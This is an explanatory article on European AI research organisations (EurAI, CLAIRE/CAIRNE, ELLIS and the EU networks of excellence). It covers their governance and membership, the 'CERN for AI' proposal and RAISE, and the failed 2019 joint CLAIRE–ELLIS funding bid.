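# EurAI and the newer European AI networks: CLAIRE, ELLIS and the EU networks of excellence

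## What are EurAI, CLAIRE, ELLIS and the EU networks of excellence?

The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), founded in 1982, is a federation of national scientific societies for artificial intelligence. Two newer bodies began in 2018. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) is a network of machine-learning researchers and the local units in which they work. The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE, renamed CAIRNE in 2024) is an association of laboratories and institutes. From 2020, the European Union also funded research consortia called networks of excellence.

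All four aim to bring together a field spread over dozens of countries, and they often recruit the same people. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell who represents European AI research when governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decide what to fund. The written record is also lopsided because much of it comes from CLAIRE, which campaigned for a policy and published its endorsements as part of the campaign.

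### EurAI, a federation of societies

EurAI began in July 1982 as the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI), which it describes as "a representative body" for the European AI community. EurAI's General Assembly adopted the present name in 2015. It is legally a Belgian non-profit association.

EurAI's membership is open only to associations, not individuals. Under its statutes, as amended on 4 May 2026, a member must be a European association engaged in AI with at least 25 active members of its own, and new members must be approved by two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Assembly (EurAI, 2026). Each country sends two representatives to the assembly, with one vote each, regardless of the size of its research community. If a country has several societies, they must agree on the two representatives, so Britain, with two member societies, has the same weight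 as Slovenia, with one. In March 2026 EurAI listed 26 societies, including some from non-EU countries such as Switzerland, Norway, Israel and Russia.

The assembly elects a board of at least three directors from among the representatives. Directors are elected for two years, can serve up to three terms in a row, and are unpaid unless the assembly decides otherwise.

EurAI's stated aims are modest: to promote AI science and technology in Europe, encourage teaching, publish a newsletter (a "European journal of information" in its older charter) and sponsor a conference every two years. The 2026 amendment also kept an outdated aim, the promotion of a European computer network. The statutes don't cover running laboratories or funding research. They do provide for a subcommittee on activities within the European Community, the EU's forerunner. The older charter contained the same clause, so EurAI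 had a formal place for European policy long before anyone proposed CLAIRE or ELLIS, though the clause doesn't show how much EurAI used it.

EurAI is best known for the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). The statutes call the conference biennial, which is also out of date, since it has met every year from 2022 on. The 29th ECAI took place in Bremen from 15 to 21 August 2026 (Smith, 2026, *#IJCAI-ECAI 2026*). It was held jointly with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's worldwide general conference, which usually draws more than 3,000 people, according to IJCAI (2026).

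Since 1999 EurAI has also named EurAI Fellows, who may make up at most 3 per cent of the combined membership of its societies. According to EurAI's *How to apply to the Fellows program*, a candidate must belong to a member society and has usually worked in AI for at least ten years since the doctorate. Either a society or two existing Fellows from different countries can nominate a candidate. Fellows are honoured for past work and receive a certificate and a lunch at ECAI.

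EurAI listed the ACAI courses (Advanced Course on AI) for students and the journal *AI Communications* among its activities on its former website. In 2026 it offered travel grants for ESSAI, the European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence. It also gives a yearly dissertation award and sponsors specialist conferences that other groups organise.

The presidency passed from Gerhard Lakemeyer of Germany to Barry O'Sullivan of Ireland in 2018, and from O'Sullivan to Carles Sierra of Spain in 2020. Sierra served until 2024. The president after that was Holger Hoos, one of the three founders of CLAIRE. The latest board list from EurAI, which dates from December 2025, has these members beside Hoos:

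- Marija Slavkovik, vice-president
- Tony Belpaeme, treasurer and secretary
- Ulises Cortés, dissertation award
- Giuseppe di Giacomo, ESSAI and the Fellows programme
- Fredrik Heintz, EU relations
- Manolis Koubarakis, sponsored conferences

Hoos was already on EurAI's board before 2024. EurAI's *Board Composition* lists him on the board that the assembly elected in September 2020, along with Heintz, Slavkovik, Cortés and di Giacomo. If those five served without a break, the three-term limit would require them to leave in 2026 at the latest.

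### CLAIRE, a confederation of laboratories

Hoos, then at Leiden University, launched CLAIRE on 18 June 2018 with Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). They published a vision document signed by 600 senior researchers and other "key stakeholders", by CLAIRE's own count. The timing was partly due to politics, as 25 European countries had signed a letter of intent on 10 April that year to do more together on AI, and the Commission had published a preliminary AI strategy two weeks later. CLAIRE also credits the call for ELLIS, published that April, as an inspiration.

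CLAIRE began as a campaign with no formal structure, and its three founders did most of the work unpaid. Its most prominent idea was a "CERN for AI", a large, jointly funded European research facility modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CLAIRE became a non-profit association under Belgian law on 31 January 2020, with headquarters in The Hague and offices in several other cities. It represents its members' interests, runs events and takes part in EU projects, but sells no AI products or services.

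Only organisations can be members of CLAIRE. Research groups and institutes make up its Research Network, and companies have a separate Innovation Network. Individuals can sign as supporters, and more than 3,900 had done so by the time CLAIRE described them as "the vast majority of Europe's AI community". That claim is doubtful, because on the same page CLAIRE put the staff of its member groups alone at more than 24,000.

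About three years after the launch, CLAIRE divided both networks into levels. Gold members pay, Green members join free, and Associate members are outside Europe. It moved all existing members of the Research Network to the free level, from which they could upgrade. The network then had over 400 laboratories and companies. More recently, CAIRNE's *Projects & Collaborations* reports more than 500 member institutions with over 27,000 experts, but also says that "limited resources" keep CAIRNE to a small number of EU projects. Free membership helps the network grow but doesn't bring in money for staff.

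CLAIRE became CAIRNE for legal reasons, not because of policy. CAIRNE says that someone else held a trademark on the old acronym, and that after five years of undisputed use it faced a legal challenge and gave up the acronym on its lawyers' advice. The new acronym, which members pronounce "kern", came into use on 1 October 2024, according to L3S, a German research centre and Gold member. The full legal name stayed the same.

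### ELLIS, a network of selected researchers

ELLIS started with an open letter dated 24 April 2018 (ELLIS 2018). Almost 200 machine-learning researchers signed it, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. They complained that American companies were hiring away the best people in European universities and that basic research was moving into industrial laboratories under foreign control. They asked for an intergovernmental organisation like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, with sites in several countries chosen only for academic excellence.

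ELLIS was founded on 6 December 2018 in Montreal at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. ELLIS (2018) listed Audi, Bosch, Porsche and Siemens as supporters, along with Amazon, Facebook and Google, even though the initiative was meant to counter brain drain. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, one of the initiators, told Science|Business that such firms would recruit through ELLIS but "would do that anyway", and that it was better to have their laboratories in Europe than to lose the students to California. No public money had been offered at that point.

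ELLIS grew into a society of individuals attached to local units, mostly at existing universities and institutes, rather than the intergovernmental laboratory described in the letter. Basic membership is fairly open. ELLIS's *Members* lists the conditions as a doctorate, a strong record at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, and some tie to Europe. Fellows, who have more than ten years of research experience, and Scholars, who are at an earlier stage, have to pass a selection. In the 2025–2026 round, the units and research programmes put forward 265 different people, 228 nominations met the formal conditions, and the committee accepted 160. ELLIS announced on 29 October 2026 that this brought the total to 701 Fellows and Scholars from 25 countries. The committee accepted 70 per cent of the eligible nominations, but the main filter comes earlier, because nobody enters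 the round without a nomination from inside the network.

ELLIS Fellows evaluate the units. Five passed in the latest round, including the first in Ireland and Norway, which brought the total to 49, ELLIS reported the same day. ELLIS expects each unit to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years. In its guidelines for proposals, ELLIS divides this into at least €500,000 for permanent researchers' salaries and at least €1 million for the rest of the team and other costs, and asks for a yearly fee of €20,000 to run the society. Since permanent salaries count, part of the sum is presumably money a university would spend anyway. Sponsors also contribute. According to ELLIS's *Sponsorships & Donations*, the trading and research firm G-Research has funded scholarships for 36 student researchers since 2026.

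ELLIS and CLAIRE agreed early on to endorse each other's proposals as complementary, but they differ in scope. CLAIRE wants investment in all of AI, including older branches such as planning and automated reasoning, in which a programmer or expert writes down rules and knowledge for the machine to use. After talks with CLAIRE, ELLIS added a note to its open letter in which the signatories argued that it was important to keep the focus on learning-based methods, which they believed were driving the current revolution and were the best route to human-level intelligence.

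EurAI is closer to CLAIRE on this point. In its advice to Fellowship candidates, EurAI singles out ECAI, IJCAI and the American AAAI, all general AI conferences. ELLIS includes none of these among the example conferences it gives its applicants. A researcher could have a very successful career publishing at one group of conferences and rarely at the other, though many publish at both.

### EU networks of excellence, and how the four compare

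An EU network of excellence is a consortium of research centres that the EU funds for a fixed number of years to work on a shared AI research agenda. According to CLAIRE's *Projects & Collaborations*, the purpose is to bring the best teams into closer contact until they reach "a critical mass" that lets Europe compete internationally.

ELLIS also calls itself a network of excellence, but it is a standing society, whereas the EU projects come to an end. Some of the EU projects build directly on ELLIS, such as ELIAS, a 48-month project on AI for sustainability with 35 partners in 17 countries. According to ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS*, an institution can apply to the project's "virtual centre of excellence" only if it already belongs to an ELLIS unit.

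| | Who can join | How members get in | Main purpose | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurAI | AI societies with at least 25 active members | Two-thirds vote of the General Assembly | Promoting AI science and teaching; the ECAI conference | Statutes name no source; the General Assembly approves the budget |
| CLAIRE (CAIRNE) | Laboratories, institutes and companies | Join at Gold, Green or Associate level | Representing members; strengthening research across all of AI | Gold members' fees; EU projects |
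| ELLIS | Machine-learning researchers; institutions that host a unit | Fellows and Scholars: nomination and selection. Units: evaluation by Fellows | Basic research in machine learning; doctoral training | Host institutions, unit fees, sponsors, EU and national projects |
| EU network of excellence | Research centres | As partners in an EU-funded consortium | Joint work on a set research agenda | EU grant for a fixed term |

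EurAI represents societies, CLAIRE represents laboratories, and ELLIS is made up of researchers chosen by their peers. One person can be involved in all three. A professor in Milan can pay dues to the Italian AI society, which belongs to EurAI, work in an institute that has joined CLAIRE, and hold an ELLIS fellowship through the Milan unit, while an EU network funds one of her doctoral students. All of these organisations can then count her, directly or indirectly, so their membership figures cannot be added together. When two of them support the same proposal, the number of separate people behind it may be much smaller than the two totals suggest.

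The overlap is limited because the entry rules favour different places. Any country with an active AI society can have two votes in EurAI, the same as Germany. A country gets an ELLIS unit only after an institution there commits the money and satisfies the Fellows. Ireland and Norway met those conditions only in October 2026, eight years after O'Sullivan became EurAI's president and Irgens helped to found CLAIRE from Oslo.

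## Why did EurAI back CLAIRE, and what became of the "CERN for AI"?

EurAI and most of the national AI societies backed CLAIRE within three months of its launch. EurAI does not appear to have published its reasons, but the most likely ones are that CLAIRE wanted money for every branch of AI and every part of Europe. The large central facility CLAIRE asked for still doesn't exist in 2026. The European Commission has instead started the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a much smaller programme that links existing institutions.

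### The 2018 plan

The idea of a "CERN for AI" is slightly older than CLAIRE. Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek cited an October 2017 position paper on it in *A European Vision for AI*, the document that launched CLAIRE. They proposed a network of new and existing laboratories that would agree on the main research questions and work on them together. Some of these laboratories would become regional Centres of Excellence. The CLAIRE Hub, at the centre of the network, would be a new facility with a large computing centre, robotics laboratories and sites for testing AI in transport, farming and automated experiments. In a shorter paper, CLAIRE described the computing centre as "Google-scale".

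The Hub would employ programmers and technicians but no permanent researchers, because CLAIRE thought a hub with its own scientists would drain talent from the member laboratories. Scientists would instead visit for a sabbatical or a shorter stay to use equipment they lacked at home.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence*, which the think tank submitted to the Commission before RAISE began, also supported a "CERN for AI" but called for in-house research teams. It argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made their breakthroughs by bringing elite researchers and huge computing resources together. A team of visitors would probably struggle to build a large AI model, so CLAIRE's rule protected its members but somewhat limited what the Hub could do.

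Hoos and colleagues mainly borrowed CERN's way of working, in which physics laboratories across Europe jointly choose research questions, develop experiments and publish results, with support from a central facility. They also wanted a "trademark" as well known as CERN's. They expected CLAIRE to be more spread out than CERN, because AI depends less on a single experimental facility, and to work much more closely with industry.

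CLAIRE put the total cost at about ten times that of a FET Flagship, "in the same ballpark as CERN", over at least ten years. Flagships were very large EU research projects. The first two, on graphene and the human brain, began in 2013 with planned budgets of about €1 billion each over ten years. CLAIRE gave no figure in euros, but its estimate implies roughly €10 billion, or €1 billion a year over ten years, which is close to CERN's annual budget. CLAIRE expected the EU, national governments and industry to share the cost.

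Besides the Hub, the money would pay for fellowships, "moonshot" projects and basic research. Hoos and colleagues wanted a substantial part of it awarded to researchers based on their track record, as in a German grant that gave up to €1.25 million for a five-page proposal. CLAIRE's plan also included summer schools and research awards. EurAI already ran courses and gave a dissertation award, so it was backing a plan that would do some of EurAI's work on a far bigger budget.

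### EurAI's endorsement

About 100 people attended CLAIRE's symposium at Norway House in Brussels on 7 September 2018. The programme in CLAIRE's *Brussels Symposium 2018* (2018) lists a "Welcome from EurAI" by Barry O'Sullivan, then EurAI's president, just before a talk by the head of the Commission's robotics and AI unit. According to CLAIRE's press release of 10 September, *We Need to Take Bold Steps to Keep Europe Competitive* (2018), EurAI "strongly endorsed" the initiative and supported it along with most of Europe's national AI associations.

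O'Sullivan's own words were milder. He said the symposium showed how the community "can begin to work together towards a large strategic concept", and called CLAIRE "very much a step in the right direction". He mentioned neither the Hub nor the funding. CLAIRE presented these remarks as part of his address to the meeting, but he must have written them afterwards, since he refers to "Friday's" symposium.

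It isn't clear whether EurAI also helped to pay for the event. CLAIRE names EurAI as one of seven sponsors on its symposium page, but thanks only the other six in the press release. It gives no amounts in either place.

CLAIRE also has official letters of support from EurAI, nine governments and over 30 scientific associations, among others, according to its *About* page. The text of EurAI's letter does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether EurAI endorsed the Hub and a budget the size of CERN's or only the general aim. CLAIRE also doesn't explain whether EurAI's General Assembly voted on it or the board decided alone.

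By the time of the symposium, 17 national AI societies and research institutes backed CLAIRE, according to DFKI's *Scientists from all across Europe meet to strengthen Europe's global position*. Leiden University (2019) counted 20 national AI associations the following February. A month later, CLAIRE (2019) claimed the support of "all internationally active national AI associations in Europe". None of these accounts is independent, since Slusallek worked at DFKI and Hoos at Leiden.

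The March claim also looks exaggerated. CLAIRE's *Organisations* lists about twenty national societies but not the French one, AFIA, even though two former AFIA presidents publicly supported CLAIRE.

CLAIRE had especially strong support among EurAI Fellows. Hoos and colleagues named 164 key supporters on 3 September 2018 and marked about 110 of them, or two-thirds, as EurAI Fellows. The list includes O'Sullivan, his predecessor, Gerhard Lakemeyer, and both of his successors, Carles Sierra and Hoos. CLAIRE (2024) counted only 114 Fellows among its supporters in May 2024, so nearly all of them seem to have signed in the first eleven weeks. With so many Fellows and member societies already in favour, EurAI would have found it hard to stay out.

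### Did "all of AI" win EurAI over?

CLAIRE's slogan was "all of AI, all of Europe", and the first half probably appealed to EurAI most, though this is an inference that no EurAI source confirms. Hoos and colleagues wanted Europe to invest not only in machine learning but also in knowledge representation and reasoning, planning, search and multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and interact. EurAI's members had worked in those fields for decades. According to I/O Magazine (2018), ELLIS wanted much better support for machine learning and closely related areas, so a specialist in planning would have gained much more from CLAIRE's proposal.

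CLAIRE's *FAQ* answers "Absolutely not" to the question of whether AI is nowadays just machine learning. It gives the example of automated reasoning, which engineers use to make complex hardware and software reliable, including the chips that run machine learning. In the autumn of 2018, CLAIRE's *Memo on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe* added the economic argument that Canada and others had bet mostly on machine learning, whereas Europe was strong in several areas and could gain by combining them.

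Several EurAI Fellows gave the same reason for supporting CLAIRE, which was its breadth. Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven, in CLAIRE's *Quotes*, compared a narrow focus on deep learning to believing that the invention of rubber tyres could also lead to better car engines. Wolfgang Bibel of Darmstadt was glad that CLAIRE covered "all of AI rather than just one of its techniques currently en vogue". Alan Bundy of Edinburgh thought that statistical machine learning was reaching its limits, especially in explaining its results, and that the next stage would also need logic.

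The heads of the national societies mostly raised other points. Piero Poccianti of the Italian society did want a strategy covering all research areas, but Tibor Bosse of the Benelux association stressed human-centred AI, and Mitja Luštrek of the Slovenian society wanted better planning, organisation and funding. Bertie Müller, who chaired one of the two British societies, hoped that CLAIRE would keep the benefits of AI from concentrating in a few leading clusters, while O'Sullivan emphasised integration.

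These remarks fit the second half of the slogan better. Every country has two votes in EurAI, so a promise to spread centres across the continent would please more of its members than ELLIS's proposal to choose sites only for academic excellence. Both motives probably counted. The Fellows' remarks are good evidence of what some senior members thought, but weaker evidence of why the federation acted. Supporting CLAIRE didn't mean opposing ELLIS, since Hoos and colleagues described the ELLIS letter as "well-aligned" with their own vision.

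The scientific argument now looks somewhat weaker. The Centre for Future Generations told the Commission in its submission that general-purpose models were already outdoing specialised systems at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness. Those models come from machine learning, which is closer to what the ELLIS signatories had expected. However, Science|Business (2025) reported that the Commission wants a "moonshot" project on forms of AI beyond large language models in the research programme that starts in 2028.

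### From the lighthouse centre to RAISE

In September 2018, *The Economist* expected the Commission to announce a loose research network without a central hub. CLAIRE quoted this in its memo and agreed that such a network would probably fail.

CLAIRE had reason to hope for more in February 2020, when the Commission called for "a lighthouse center of AI research and innovation" in a white paper on AI. The next day, CLAIRE announced that the Commission's plan "adopts all key parts" of its vision. DFKI published the press release as *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research*. Slusallek treated the lighthouse centre as the hub that CLAIRE had been asking for.

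The likeness was real, but CLAIRE claimed too much. A white paper presents ideas for consultation and commits no money, and CLAIRE could name no site, budget or opening date for the centre. CLAIRE also had an obvious interest in claiming the credit. From 2020 the Commission instead funded networks of excellence linking existing laboratories, much as *The Economist* had predicted.

The CERN comparison came back in 2024. In March the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. In July Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (Reddel and Pataki, 2024) quotes her as calling this "similar to the approach taken with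 CERN".

The title of the Commission's 2025 consultation still included the proposed council. CERN and three other intergovernmental laboratories replied that their own forms of governance would be a solid foundation for a shared European effort (EMBL, *A European Strategy for AI in Science*, 2025). By October, RAISE had replaced the council in the title.

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) describes RAISE as a "virtual European institute". It is meant to advance AI and to help scientists in other fields use it. In CLAIRE's plan, science had been only one application of AI among many. RAISE's core consists of networks of excellence, such as one for materials science, and a network of "Frontier AI Labs". Science|Business reported that at the launch in Copenhagen in November 2025, Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission director, said RAISE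 would not create a new physical institute. Its "Hub", which opened on 15 October 2026, is an online gateway to information and communities, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026), whereas CLAIRE had used the word for a building full of computers and robots.

The RAISE pilot is worth €107 million, mostly in calls for 2026 and 2027, while CLAIRE's request implied €10 billion over ten years. The pilot is therefore about 1 per cent of the request in total, and about a twentieth of it per year. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 107m resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025), the Commission has also set aside €600 million for access to AI gigafactories, which are huge clusters of AI chips. Adding that brings the total to about 7 per cent of the request. The size of the pilot is a little uncertain, since the 2026 and 2027 calls that Science|Business lists add up to €120 million.

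Overall EU spending on AI research is far larger. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, put more than €8 billion into AI in its first five years, or about €1.6 billion a year, by the Commission's count. The Commission wants to raise this to over €3 billion a year. The EU already spends more each year than CLAIRE asked for, though CLAIRE presumably wanted its money on top of that, so a shortage of money alone can't explain why there is no central facility. The existing money goes to many separate projects, the "usual funding" that the 2018 symposium had wanted to get away from.

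Companies and foundations are now adding to RAISE. In October 2026 the Commission named the first to make pledges, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026):

- the Novo Nordisk Foundation
- Nvidia
- Elsevier
- Sanofi
- Frontiers
- Mistral
- Google DeepMind

The Commission mainly wants contributions in kind, such as computing time, software licences, data and access to AI models. The Brussels Times reported no total value for the pledges, so nobody can yet add them to the public money. CERN itself has joined as Mistral's partner in building a large AI model for physics.

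Many people at the Copenhagen launch welcomed RAISE but thought it too small, too slow or too vague. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes a yearly report on the AI industry, told Science|Business that he had listened to three sessions on RAISE and still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". He thought EU investments in AI were 10 to 100 times too small. The heads of two groups of research universities supported the plan but wanted more money. Some projects may not start until 2028 or 2029, and Anna Kreshuk of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory pointed out that Horizon Europe gives them little room to change their plans as the science advances. Max Reddel argued in the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* that RAISE was "trying to do too many things at once" and that the Commission should have chosen between computing access for academics, an agency for high-risk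 projects and a true frontier laboratory.

CAIRNE, as CLAIRE is now called, went further. In *The European Commission is playing with words* (early 2026), Hoos and Irgens argued that the Commission had taken over a popular phrase and changed its meaning. They listed six attributes behind CERN's success and found no "CERN model" in any of the Commission's initiatives. Their case rests on a CAIRNE report of December 2025, according to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the university association CESAER.

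| | CLAIRE's plan, 2018 | The CERN model, as Hoos and Irgens describe it | RAISE, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Laboratories across Europe and one central hub | One physically concentrated centre | No new physical institute |
| Legal basis | Left open | International treaty | Commission strategy and EU grants |
| Money | EU, national governments and industry | Public money only, secured by treaty | EU grants; pledges from companies and foundations |
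| Researchers | Visit the hub and return home | Visit the centre and return home | Linked through networks |

RAISE clearly fails this test, but parts of CLAIRE's original plan would have failed it too. In 2018 the founders expected industry to help pay and thought AI needed less concentration than physics. They now treat public funding and a single site as part of the model. The stricter version makes sense if the aim is to compete with American companies with enormous computing resources. But it means that the founders, as well as the Commission, have changed what a "CERN for AI" is.

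EurAI does not appear to have taken a public position on RAISE or on a "CERN for AI" since 2024. Hoos was EurAI's president when the article came out, but he and Irgens signed it as members of CAIRNE's board, with no mention of EurAI.

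## Why did CLAIRE and ELLIS bid separately for EU network money, and where did EurAI stand?

CLAIRE and ELLIS tried to write a joint bid for EU research money in the summer of 2019, but the talks broke down in September. By CLAIRE's account, they disagreed about how strongly the project should focus on human-centred AI and who would coordinate it. ELLIS does not appear to have published its own account. Each side then won its own grant, so the failure probably did little harm to either. EurAI supported CLAIRE's bid to coordinate the winning networks, but the ELLIS-led consortium did too, so EurAI was not siding against ELLIS.

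### Good terms in 2018

On 27 June 2018, nine days after its launch, CLAIRE announced that it had agreed with supporters of ELLIS to push together for shared infrastructure, including computing "at Google scale". Many researchers already supported both initiatives. CLAIRE was in close contact with ELLIS about how to approach the Commission, and had brought ELLIS supporters into its advisory group on machine learning.

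CLAIRE and ELLIS both hoped for EU funding. In December 2018, ELLIS expected to start small, with companies paying for a few doctoral positions and fellowships, as Kelly and Wallace (2018) reported in *New artificial intelligence lab aims to keep top minds in Europe*. Bernhard Schölkopf told them that ELLIS would also seek EU support.

### The ICT-48 call

The opportunity came with ICT-48, a funding call under Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme. According to the call text, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, in the EU's research database CORDIS, the Commission planned to fund up to four research networks with about €12 million each, and a project to coordinate them with about €2 million. That adds up to €50 million, the amount it later awarded.

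Each network had to pursue a shared research agenda, involve companies, train doctoral students and become a "virtual center of excellence" in its field. It could pass on up to 20 per cent of its grant to outsiders. The coordination project would help the networks organise events, exchange good practice and reach industry and the public.

Applications were due on 13 November 2019, according to CERN's slides on the call, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* (2019). By CLAIRE's count, 14 research consortia and two coordination projects applied. CLAIRE's members and supporters were deeply involved in at least six of the research bids and took part in both coordination bids.

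Applicants could choose among several topics, including robotics, interaction with humans and hardware for AI, but CLAIRE and ELLIS both chose the foundations of AI. The Commission wanted to end "fragmented and duplicated efforts", so there was a risk that it would fund only one of the two similar bids.

CLAIRE called the funding "very limited" but expected the call to prepare the ground for much larger sums. Leading a winning network could therefore bring later influence as well as immediate funding, which may explain why choosing a coordinator became so difficult.

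### How the talks broke down

CLAIRE published the most detailed account of the talks on 18 December 2019, as an appendix to an update. It based the account on notes and e-mails, which members of its own leadership had reviewed, and sent a slightly shorter version to the ELLIS board.

When CLAIRE announced its plans for the call, it invited ELLIS to join two bids, one for a research network on the foundations of AI and one for the coordination project. ELLIS first replied positively, but in early July its board told CLAIRE that it preferred to concentrate on its own network bid while exploring whether the two network bids could be merged. It had also found nobody to help write the coordination bid.

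CLAIRE tried again in mid-August to merge the two network bids, and this time ELLIS was interested. Arnold Smeulders and Samuel Kaski negotiated for ELLIS, and Fredrik Heintz and Holger Hoos for CLAIRE. Heintz coordinated CLAIRE's planned network, TAILOR. CLAIRE wanted to talk informally first, but Smeulders and Kaski declined.

ELLIS proposed a merged network in which both organisations would have equal representation. CLAIRE was willing to accept this on two conditions:

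- The network had to keep a highly visible focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI. CLAIRE uses "human-centred" for AI that is transparent and fair and that complements human intelligence instead of replacing it.
- The two sides had to share the role of coordinator, or else Heintz had to take it, because CLAIRE thought its own bid was broader and further developed.

EU rules require a single coordinating institution, which made sharing difficult. CLAIRE suggested Heintz's university, Linköping, because it had supporters of both organisations. According to CLAIRE, ELLIS would not consider this and did not seem to want the focus on human-centred AI either.

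ELLIS then made a different offer, the "room in your house" proposal. CLAIRE would keep TAILOR, and ELLIS would fully control one work package, a part of the project with its own tasks and a sizeable budget. Some people in CLAIRE worried about how this would look from outside and whether it would lead to real scientific cooperation, but CLAIRE accepted the offer in full on 14 September.

Five days later, with eight weeks left before the deadline, the ELLIS negotiators withdrew it. The two teams submitted separate bids without coordinating them. Much later, ELLIS told CLAIRE that the plan had depended on getting rooms "in more houses than one", presumably work packages in other consortia, which it had failed to get.

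ELLIS has not replied publicly, so its reasons are partly guesswork, but its position looks reasonable even by CLAIRE's account. ELLIS had offered equal terms, and a coordinator from CLAIRE's leadership would have favoured CLAIRE, even at a university with supporters on both sides. A single work package would also have given ELLIS much less than its own network.

The disagreement about human-centred AI faded quickly. CLAIRE noted in the same update that ELLIS now appeared to have embraced the theme, and the Commission had named "ethical and trustworthy" AI as an aim of the call. *European Network of AI Excellence Centres publishes strategic research agenda*, an announcement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that ELISE, the network ELLIS proposed, later published a research agenda for trustworthy AI. If ELLIS could take up the theme within three months, the question of who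 would control the project was probably harder to resolve.

### Who won

In March 2020 the Commission chose five projects:

| Project | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | Foundations of trustworthy AI, combining learning, reasoning and optimisation | Fredrik Heintz, Linköping University |
| HumanE-AI-Net | AI that enhances human intelligence | Paul Lukowicz, DFKI |
| AI4Media | AI for media and society | Yiannis Kompatsiaris, Centre for Research and Technology Hellas |
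| ELISE | Fundamental AI research driven by machine learning | Samuel Kaski, Aalto University |
| VISION | Coordination of the four networks | Holger Hoos, Leiden University |

In a press release that DFKI published as *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, CLAIRE stressed that its members coordinated four of the five and mentioned ELISE only as "one additional network". ELISE, the network on the ELLIS side, had won €12 million with top scores, according to Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe’s AI excellence*. The university took the scores as proof that machine learning is at the core of modern AI research.

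Schölkopf congratulated the other winners in the same announcement and said that "a diversity of approaches is the key". This may be the closest ELLIS came to arguing publicly for separate networks.

CLAIRE's count is correct but overstates its role in the winning bids. It already had over 350 member groups and institutions, so some of them were likely to lead winning bids whatever CLAIRE did. Three months earlier, CLAIRE had listed the HumanE AI consortium among the "other key players" it wanted closer ties with, so HumanE-AI-Net was hardly CLAIRE's own project in the way TAILOR and VISION were.

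The "broad mandate" was also limited. VISION, the coordination project, had about 4 per cent of the total budget. Under the call text, its job was to help the research networks work together, and it had no authority over them.

The two camps also overlapped. HumanE-AI-Net included members of ELLIS, and CLAIRE counts 12 of its own members within ELISE's 23 partners. Those 12 may come from fewer than 12 partners, because one university can contain several member groups. For example, CLAIRE's *Projects & Collaborations* lists 31 members within VISION's nine partners.

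Bidding separately turned out well for both sides. A merged network would probably have received about €12 million, whereas TAILOR and ELISE could each get about that much. But it was risky, since ten of the 14 research bids failed.

The grants were small once divided among the partners. TAILOR had 54 partners in 20 countries, according to CORDIS, and about 100 other laboratories joined its network. If TAILOR received the standard €12 million, each partner got an average of about €220,000 over the networks' four years, roughly enough to employ one junior researcher.

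The networks still cooperated. All four joined VISION in setting up the International AI Doctoral Academy, which offers courses to doctoral students. TAILOR and ELISE, whose teams had failed to merge their bids, jointly led work on a research agenda for all the networks. In September 2021 CLAIRE and ELLIS shared the €100,000 German AI Prize from the newspaper *WELT*. Hoos told Leiden University that many of his ELLIS colleagues were "also affiliated with CLAIRE".

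### Where EurAI stood

EurAI wrote a letter of support for VISION. So did the Italian research ministry, the European associations for big data and robotics, and nine of the 14 research consortia, including ELLIS's own, ELISE, according to CLAIRE. Since ELISE also supported the project, EurAI was not choosing between CLAIRE and ELLIS. The letter probably meant less than EurAI's endorsement of CLAIRE in 2018, because it concerned a small project that most of the field's organised groups supported.

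EurAI was not one of VISION's nine partners. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation*, lists six partners as links to CLAIRE, two as links to ELLIS, and only one, University College Cork, as a link to EurAI. Cork presumably had this role because Barry O'Sullivan, EurAI's president until 2020, is a professor there.

EurAI does not appear to have been a funded partner in any of the research networks either. This isn't surprising, because the Commission wanted research centres and companies, and EurAI runs no laboratories.

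EurAI's closer ties to the projects were through individuals. Heintz, who led TAILOR, was also president of the Swedish AI Society, according to CLAIRE. He and Hoos, CLAIRE's two negotiators from 2019, were on EurAI's new board in September 2020, the month TAILOR and VISION began.

EurAI also seems never to have commented on the failed talks or endorsed ELLIS as it had endorsed CLAIRE. On 9 December 2019, less than four weeks after the deadline for bids, a EurAI representative spoke at the opening of CLAIRE's headquarters in The Hague, according to CLAIRE's *Updates*. EurAI was clearly closer to CLAIRE at that point, but its silence about ELLIS is weak evidence that it objected. CLAIRE collected official letters of support as part of its campaign, and ELLIS may never have asked EurAI for one.

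### The later networks

The Commission originally planned VISION for 36 months from September 2020, according to AI4Europe, but the project ran for 48, until August 2024. ELISE ended the same month, according to ELLIS's *ELISE*. The other three networks of the first group also finished that year, according to VISION4AI, the website of VISION, the coordination project.

By then, the Commission was funding five more networks under Horizon Europe. ELSA and euROBIN started in 2022, and ELIAS, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD in 2023. Several have narrower subjects than TAILOR or ELISE. ELSA works on safe and secure AI, euROBIN on robotics, and dAIEDGE on AI that runs on local devices instead of in data centres. euROBIN also holds competitions in which teams share their software and earn credit when a rival team uses it.

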